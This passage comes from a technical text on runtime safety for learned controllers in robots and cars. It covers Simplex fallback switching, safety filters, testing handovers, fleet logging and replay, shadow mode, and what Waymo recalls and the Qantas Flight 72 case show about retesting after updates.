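These distances assume the car holds its speed during the delay. If the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for those 0.2 seconds, the car reaches 15.6 m/s and needs 23.3 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle after all. The prediction x′ has to include whatever the learned controller does until the fallback takes over.

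### Replacing an action or correcting it

The Simplex switch replaces the learned controller's action completely, whereas a safety filter changes it only as much as needed to keep the system safe. Safety filters often use a control barrier function like the one in the section on perception errors.

Suppose the lane-keeping car (b = 1, no delay) must stay within 0.6 metres of the centre, and a faulty policy always commands 0.2, so each command moves the car 0.2 metres to the left. A simple filter lets the car reach 0.6 metres and then reduces every command to zero. The car stays at the limit, where a gust could push it past. With Simplex, a fallback with K = 0.5 takes over at 0.6 metres and steers back towards the centre. But if a good policy's command would take the car only slightly past the limit, the filter keeps most of that command, whereas Simplex discards it.

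*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) lists several drawbacks of filters. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and for some plants the problem can take unpredictably long to solve or have no solution. Small fluctuations near the limit can also turn the correction on and off rapidly. A third option, blending, mixes the commands of both controllers and gives the fallback more weight near the limit. Blending avoids abrupt changes, but conflicting commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the blended command may steer straight into it.

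### Switching back

Simplex can also switch rapidly between the policy and the fallback. In the lane example, the fallback moves the car from 0.6 to 0.3 metres, and the faulty policy resumes at once because its next action is within the limit again. After a few more steps, the car alternates between about 0.2 and 0.4 metres, and the controller changes at every step. This wears out the steering. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can even make the plant unstable, as a quickly changing gain can.

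One way to reduce switching between controllers is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it. If the learned controller may resume only within 0.05 metres of the centre, it steers for two steps and the fallback steers for four, so control switches twice in six steps instead of six times.

A handover can also include a dwell time, a minimum period under the fallback controller. Jäger and colleagues (2025) set it to 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in their simulations. Their simulated delivery robot had to follow a path with sharp corners. With a fully trained policy and the fallback together, the robot averaged 0.492 metres per second and strayed up to 0.708 metres from the path. With the fallback alone, it averaged 0.490 metres per second and strayed up to 0.539 metres. The learned controller therefore brought practically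 no benefit on this path. On a gently curving path, it raised the average speed from 0.498 to 0.543 metres per second.

### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two physical systems that use neural networks. In both, the network runs in one part of the computer, and the monitor and fallback run in another. A program called a hypervisor separates the two, so that a crash or cyber-attack on the network's side does not disable the fallback.

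One system is a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to balance upright. The fallback is a conventional proportional controller. Nesti and colleagues approximate its recoverable set by an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx < 1,

where x contains the angles and speeds of the rod and arm, and P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left side is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback takes over at 1, and the network resumes when the value drops below 0.1. In one experiment, somebody pushed the rod, and the network's response drove it towards instability. The fallback brought it back, and the network resumed.

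The monitor saves computing time by checking the present state instead of the predicted one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong command could in principle carry the rod beyond recovery before the switch acts, but they never saw this happen. In simulations with the plant's parameters varied by 5%, the fallback recovered from every state they tried at the edge of the ellipsoid, though wear could easily change a motor by more than that.

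The other system is an AgileX Scout Mini, a small rover that drives through a corridor about 20 metres long. As the rover nears an obstacle, the safety software limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and at the closest range stops it. An operator has to confirm the stop before the network can resume. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software commanded a stop within one LiDAR period of 100 milliseconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands, the speed limits took effect and the rover completed the course without a stop.

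They also tested the rover's stopping distance for obstacles ahead, at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. They made the safety zones at the sides smaller because larger ones would have caused too many false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. The frontal test therefore doesn't show that the rover would avoid a side wall at full speed. The paper describes individual runs and gives no failure rates.

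### A recoverable set for the wrong plant

The recoverable set depends on the plant as much as on the fallback. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 28.1 m, even with no delay. If the switching rule is still based on braking at 6 m/s² and triggers the fallback at the last permitted moment, the car hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s.

In the 2025 study by Jäger and colleagues, a simulated robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. From almost 1.2 million simulated runs of the fallback controller, they concluded that the robot would never stray more than 0.681 metres. They then tested the fallback with a policy whose training they had deliberately stopped early. On a path with sharp corners, the robot strayed up to 2.753 metres under this policy alone and up to 0.936 metres with the fallback. This was within the 1-metre limit but above the predicted maximum,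 because the runs behind the prediction had not covered such sharp corners. The team also tried the system on a real robot but did not report measurements.

Their 2026 design replaces the sample of runs with a calculation of the recoverable set for a simplified model of the robot. It also uses two fallback controllers, one that can recover from more states and one that recovers faster. The experimenters injected a fault that reversed the learned controller's turning commands, although a conventional controller stood in for the learned one in most tests. In a simulation that matched the simplified model, predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of its path. The table shows the largest deviations in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and on the real robot.

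| Prediction horizon | Realistic simulation, wide circle | Real robot, wide circle | Real robot, all circles and fallback combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 6.40 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 1.87 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.57 m | 0.68 m |

The wide-circle columns cover each fallback on its own. With a horizon of one step, the fallback usually took over too late on the real robot, because the simplified equations omit effects such as wheel slip and motor lag. Predicting further ahead adds a safety margin by making the fallback take over earlier, but Jäger and colleagues found this margin by trial, so the mathematical guarantee does not cover it. In the realistic simulation, predicting 0.5 seconds ahead had seemed sufficient, but this was slightly too short on the real robot.

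The robot then drove a real course three times, using a network trained by behaviour cloning and a horizon of 0.6 seconds. It stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. However, the fallback took over only three times, and the fault tests on the circles had not included this horizon.

### Shared sensors and cooperating perception

A fallback cannot correct an error in a sensor that it shares with the learned controller. If both controllers use the misaligned camera from the section on perception errors, the car settles 0.3 metres off centre whichever one steers. On the rover, the network, the monitor and the fallback all use the same LiDAR. If the LiDAR misses a box, that one error could cause the failure, keep the monitor from raising an alarm and keep the fallback from braking.

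Separate sensors or different ways of processing the data reduce this risk, but they limit the information available to the fallback. An earlier design called Perception Simplex supplements a driving network with a conventional program that finds obstacles from the geometry of LiDAR data. The program brakes the car to a full stop if the network has missed an obstacle. Since it has no information about lanes, it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path.

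*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the network and the program exchange information. The program uses the network's lane boundaries to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes hard only if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, and releases the throttle if it is in the next lane. The program also reports missed obstacles to the planner, which can propose a new path. The program then brakes only if that path is also unsafe.

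Each design ran ten times in the CARLA simulator in each of two situations. When the network missed an obstacle in its lane, the car collided in every run without the safety program and in none with either the old or the new design. When the obstacle stood near the lane, the car completed every run without the safety program, 10% with the old design and 70% with the new one. In a separate simulator, where the planner could respond to reported obstacles, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

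Bansal and colleagues prove that the exchange preserves the old design's guarantee if only the network's obstacle detection is faulty. The safety program may use lane boundaries because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's results. It must not use anything the network's obstacle detection depends on, since one fault could then disable both obstacle detectors. But lane boundaries and obstacle detections come from the same network and sensor data, so a blinded camera could corrupt both.

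When both errors occur together, the new design is riskier than the old one. Suppose a wrong lane boundary has a 10% chance of causing an accident by itself and a 50% chance of misleading the safety program, and a missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing an accident. The paper's formulas then give an accident probability of 10% for the old design, 32.5% for the new one and 55% for the network alone. The guarantee also holds only if every sensor works and obstacles stand still, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

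### When stopping is dangerous

Braking hard is not always safe either. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² from 15 metres per second, and another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first at 5.5 metres per second. The collision would be avoided if the first car braked at 3 m/s² instead, but it would then need 37.5 metres of clear road ahead to stop. The fallback therefore needs information about traffic behind the car, and a false alarm that triggers hard braking can cause an accident.

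Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so their fallback has to keep them flying. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a fallback of this kind for fighter jets. The high-performance controller it takes over from is a human pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn or concentrate too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that controlled flight into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

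Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, uses GPS and a digital terrain database, and starts a recovery at the last instant (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*). It first prompts the pilot to act, and if the pilot does not respond, it steers the aircraft away from the ground and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path (Host, *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*).

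Lockheed Martin, the developer, reports on its *Auto GCAS* product page that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. This is strong evidence that automatic recovery can work in service, but the count leaves out unnecessary interventions and failures to intervene. The recoveries also rely on a well-understood aircraft and a map of the terrain, whereas a car has to avoid obstacles that aren't on any map.

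### Testing the handover as part of the loop

The monitor, switch and fallback form a new feedback loop, because each handover changes the states that both controllers encounter next. As a result, two controllers that work well separately can fail when combined. Suppose the learned controller is holding the lane-keeping car at the centre of the sloping road (w = 0.1) with a command of −0.1. A fallback with K = 0.5 and the integral term from the section on changes after testing can also hold it there once its running sum reaches 0.1. But if the sum is still zero at the handover, the car drifts 16.5 centimetres off centre before it returns. Setting the sum to 0.1 at the handover avoids the drift. Testing either controller alone would not show that this step is missing.

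Returning control to the learned component can also fail. A network trained on smooth driving may have no examples of the state in which the fallback hands back control. A robot policy may also resume with an action chunk it computed before the alarm. Published tests cover some of these transitions better than others.

| System | Fault or disturbance | Return to the high-performance controller |
|---|---|---|
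| Pendulum, Nesti and colleagues | A push | Shown |
| Rover, Nesti and colleagues | Sudden obstacle, doubled speed commands | Not shown after a full stop |
| Delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues, 2025 | Undertrained policy | Included, after the dwell time |
| Delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues, 2026 | Reversed turning commands | Included |
| Simulated car, Bansal and colleagues | Missed obstacle | Not tested after a full stop |

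None of these tests injected a fault into a sensor that the monitor relied on. In the CARLA tests, Bansal and colleagues imitated a missed obstacle by replaying commands that the network had produced on an empty road, so the network could not respond when the safety program slowed the car. A live network might have counteracted the slowdown, for example by applying more throttle.

To test the whole arrangement, testers should inject faults into the learned controller, the shared sensors, the actuators and the switch itself. The switch can fail even when both controllers work, as when the search-and-rescue drone did not respond to a pilot who tried to take over during takeoff. Testers should trigger handovers near the edge of the recoverable set, measure the full delay from fault to physical response, and repeat the runs with a changed plant, such as a wet road. They should also trigger false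 alarms in traffic, and continue each run until the learned controller has resumed control and driven for some time.

Monitors that trigger the fallback also need to check whether the system can still do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) injected faulty high-level commands into a simulated car, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex switch that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same share as without the switch. When the monitor also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission, the car completed 73%.

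## Monitoring after release and testing again after updates

Monitors and fallback controllers react within seconds to trouble in one machine. A company that operates a fleet also runs a slower loop that changes the software itself over weeks or months. The machines record what they do. When someone notices an event that should not have happened, engineers reconstruct it, look for its cause, change the software, test the new version and install it. The machines then record what they do under the new version.

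### What a log must contain

Suppose a gust pushes the lane-keeping car towards the edge of its lane, and engineers want to know whether a new policy would have coped better. They first have to recover the gust from the log by solving the plant equation for the disturbance:

w[k] = x[k+1] − x[k] − b·u[k−d]

In an example with b = 1 and a one-step delay, the car moves from 0.2 to 0.4 metres off centre while the previous command, −0.3, takes effect. The gust therefore pushed the car 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 metres. If the log doesn't show when each command took effect, the engineers may pair the movement with the newer command, −0.1, and calculate a push of only 0.3 metres. A policy that can handle the smaller push may still fail under the real one.

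| Record | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| Time stamps from one clock for measurement, computation and actuation | To match each movement with the command that caused it |
| Version of the software, network weights, settings and map | To run the same policy again |
| Raw sensor data | To find what the network missed, since its stored estimates contain its errors |
| The policy's memory, such as commands under way and the rest of an action chunk | To restart the policy in the same condition |
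| Commands, and which controller issued them | To separate a bad command from a bad response |
| Wheel angle, speed, acceleration and position | To calculate disturbances and detect weak actuators |
| Messages from outside, such as a remote assistant's answers | To include inputs that no sensor measured |

Cars cannot upload all of this. One camera with two million pixels, at three bytes each and ten pictures per second, produces 216 gigabytes per hour before compression. A common solution is to keep the last minute or so in memory and save it only after a trigger such as hard braking or an alarm. These triggers would not record a car driving smoothly past a stopped school bus.

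### Replaying a log through changed software

Engineers can first replay the log through the software that produced it. If the replayed commands differ from the recorded ones, the log is missing something.

The replay of changed software matches what would happen on the road only until the first command that differs from the log. Suppose the log comes from the car with K = 0.5 and no delay, so it contains offsets of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 metres. Given these offsets, a new policy with K = 0.8 outputs commands of −0.8, −0.4 and −0.2. On the road, its first command would have taken the car to 0.2 metres, and its second would have been −0.16. From the second step on, the replay tests the new policy at positions the car would not have reached under that policy.

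This can hide a serious fault. With two steps of delay, the car with K = 0.5 swings around the centre and settles. If engineers replay that log through a version with K = 0.65, the commands are 30% larger but still shrink as the recorded swings shrink. In the real car, this version would be unstable because its gain is above the limit of 0.618.

A useful reconstruction therefore keeps only the logged inputs that the car does not affect, such as gusts and the shape of the road, and simulates everything that depends on the car's actions. The simulated parts include the camera images from the car's new positions and the reactions of other drivers, so the test is again subject to the reality gap. Engineers should check that the old software still fails in the reconstruction before they treat a pass by the new software as evidence that the fault is fixed.

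### Running a new version silently

A company can also install the new version beside the old one and give both the same live sensor data. Only the old version steers, while the car records what the new one would have done. This setup, often called shadow mode, tests the new version on current roads and weather, reveals software crashes, and measures computing time on the real hardware. But if the two versions have to share a processor, the new version can slow down the old one while it steers.

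Shadow mode is still an open-loop evaluation because the new version's actions never reach the plant. If the old policy keeps the car within 5 centimetres of the centre, the commands from the K = 0.5 and K = 0.65 versions differ by at most 0.0075, so the new version looks almost identical to the old one even if it would make the car unstable.

This kind of trial suits monitors better than policies. An alarm that triggers nothing does not affect the plant, so engineers can count a new monitor's false alarms under the current policy before connecting the monitor to a fallback controller.

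Eventually the new version has to steer, usually on a test track and then in a few cars. A small trial can miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 5,000 car-days, a trial with 100 cars over ten days has an 18% chance of showing it, whereas a fleet of 3,000 cars would produce it about every other day.

### Data that the deployed policy selected

Fleet data used for retraining is biased because the policy on the road determines which situations the fleet records. Like recordings of a human driver, the data may lack recoveries from large offsets. If a safety driver or fallback controller takes over at an offset of 0.6 metres, engineers also cannot tell from the log whether the policy would have recovered by itself.

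Triggers also bias the training data. Suppose engineers ask the fleet for pictures of construction zones until these make up half the training data, although only 1% of pictures on the road show one. Suppose also that pictures of construction zones are ten times as likely as other pictures to be blurred in a certain way. A network trained on this data would learn to give a picture with that blur a 91% probability of showing a construction zone, when the correct figure on the road is 9%, and the car might brake for no reason. Engineers can correct this by weighting the examples to match how often each kind occurs on the road, as in importance sampling. They can estimate those frequencies if the cars also upload a small random sample of their driving.

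Restricting a system after an incident can cut off the data needed to fix the problem. For example, if a company keeps its cars away from flooded roads, the fleet collects little data on them.

### Which evidence an update invalidates

Which tests to repeat after an update depends on what changed. Repeating all of them every time would be too slow, and repeating only the test that failed would not be enough.

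| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Closed-loop runs, bounds on perception errors, monitor thresholds | Braking and steering measurements, the fallback's recoverable set |
| New camera or lens | Bounds on perception errors, thresholds, runs with real pictures | Braking and steering measurements |
| Different computer | Delay, stability margin, outputs of the converted network | Braking and steering measurements |
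| Different tyres or brakes | Stability margin, recoverable set, the simulator's model of the car | The network's accuracy on recorded pictures |
| New city or season | Failure rates, false-alarm rates, bounds on perception errors | Stability margin, if grip and delay stay the same |

Components that have not changed may also need new tests, because their inputs can change. A planner tested with one prediction network may behave differently with a new one. Engineers also have to test for the opposite of the failure they repaired. If they make a car wait longer behind stopped buses, they should check that it still makes way for an ambulance.

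### What driverless-car recalls reveal

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. For driverless cars, the remedy is often a software update that the company has already installed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (May 2025), for example, covers 1,212 vehicles with software older than a November 2024 release.

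Three later Waymo *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* describe failures on public roads involving school buses (*25E084*, 2025), floods (*26E026*, 2026) and construction zones (*26E035*, 2026). Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles affected by these two recalls, which apparently cover the whole fleet.

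| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | Fix | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Car stops for a school bus, then drives on while the bus is still signalling | 3,067 | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | More incidents after the fix |
| May 2026 | Car slows for water on a faster road but does not stop | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April; final fix pending at filing | Cars entered flooded streets in May |
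| July 2026 | Car drives into a freeway construction zone | 3,871 | Software, 16 to 29 June 2026 | 11 incidents in closed lanes in October and November |
| November 2026 | Car enters a closed freeway lane and stays in it | 4,488 | No freeway trips; final fix pending | – |
| November 2026 | Car obeys a police officer's signals, then something blocks its view of the officer | 4,488 | Software, completed 6 November 2026 | – |

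#### School buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. The fault came from its interaction with a new input, so earlier tests of the feature no longer applied.

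The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event, which the company dates to 22 September. Eight weeks passed before every car had the repair. In that time the cars received 12 citations for this behaviour, and no collisions occurred.

The repair stopped the software from giving the blocked bus priority over the duty to wait. But on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, again passed a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, the car first stopped correctly. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were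 still extended.

Retesting only the repaired priority rule could not have found this failure, because a person gave the wrong information. The remote assistant is part of the control loop, so testers should inject wrong and late answers from the assistant just as they inject sensor faults. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that the regulator found most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had further improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

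Most of the incidents the regulator counted came after the repair, so the repair did not end the problem, but incidents may still have become rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, while almost a year passed between the repair and the inquiry. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next twelve, two thirds would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.7. A proper comparison would use incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. Outsiders cannot make this comparison, partly because the total is confidential in the regulator's document, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

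Observers outside the company also contributed evidence. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. By late November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, according to an e-mail from NHTSA's Tanya Topka to Waymo (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Bus cameras don't depend on the car's perception, so they can record a failure that the car did not register.

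#### Construction zones and floods

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

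The 13 entries happened on three days. Every car runs the same software, so a single badly marked closure can cause the same error in every car that passes it. For an estimate of the failure rate, these events are closer to three independent observations than to 13. A fleet can also drive for weeks without an incident because it hasn't encountered such a closure.

The June update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June, but Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips elsewhere.

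CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the latest incidents came after corrective actions. The June repair therefore did not solve the general problem, although it may have solved the particular cases from spring. Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Recordings from these tests will show how the software approaches a closed lane, but often not what it would have done next, because the specialist is supposed to intervene.

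On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove into it. A test of detection accuracy would have counted this as a success because the car had detected the water. Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding, which works only if the company can predict where the water will be. CBS News reported that Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were still entering flooded streets.

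### An airliner and two spikes

A similar gap in testing appeared in the case of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 whose control software was conventional, not learned. The aircraft suddenly pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean on 7 October 2008, injuring at least 119 people on board.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report in 2011 found that one of three units that measure airflow was sending false spikes in the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the flight control computers detected a spike, they used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for single spikes, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. The computers then pushed the nose down in response to the false reading.

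The investigators knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. By the rule of three, even 28 million hours without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as one in about 9 million hours. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit and later redesigned the algorithm. Tests with random, independent errors would almost never produce two spikes with exactly this spacing. A search over the time between spikes could find that spacing quickly.

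### What the rules require

The main US reporting rule for automated driving is NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies must report a crash within five days if, for example, somebody dies or needs hospital treatment, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian. They report lesser crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026).

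United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, applies in countries that have adopted it and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents the system causes, fix gaps they discover once the cars are on the road, and report critical incidents to the approval authority. The car must also store the time of events such as activation, a request for the driver to take over, or a detected collision, together with the software version. This record can show whether the system was driving, but it contains no camera images, so nobody could replay a failure from it. Regulation No. 156, in force since the same date, requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was still a draft at the start of 2026.

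The main text on machine learning in European aviation is a concept paper that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in March 2024. It is guidance rather than law, and covers only components that stop learning before approval. Under this guidance, applicants should decide which data the aircraft must record, set target values and thresholds for checking the design assumptions in service, and watch for trends that reduce safety margins. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for consultation.

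### Near misses below the threshold

The US crash order requires a report only after a crash, so it does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anybody. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's monitoring had recorded an event more than three weeks earlier. The closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 also involved no collisions, so the order did not require reports of them.

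Waiting for crashes to reveal a defect can delay its discovery by years. Suppose a fleet illegally passes two school buses per week, and one pass in 200 ends in a collision. On average, the first collision would come after almost two years and about 200 illegal passes. Recall reports cover defects that have not caused a crash, but only after the company or the regulator has recognised them.

Aviation has a lower threshold for reporting. Since November 2015, European Union Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, controllers and others to report listed occurrences, including near collisions, within 72 hours. A comparable rule for driverless cars would need a definition that software can apply to every trip, such as entering a closed lane or coming within a certain distance of a pedestrian. Even then, the car would report only what its sensors detected, so a car that failed to recognise a closed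 lane would not record entering it.
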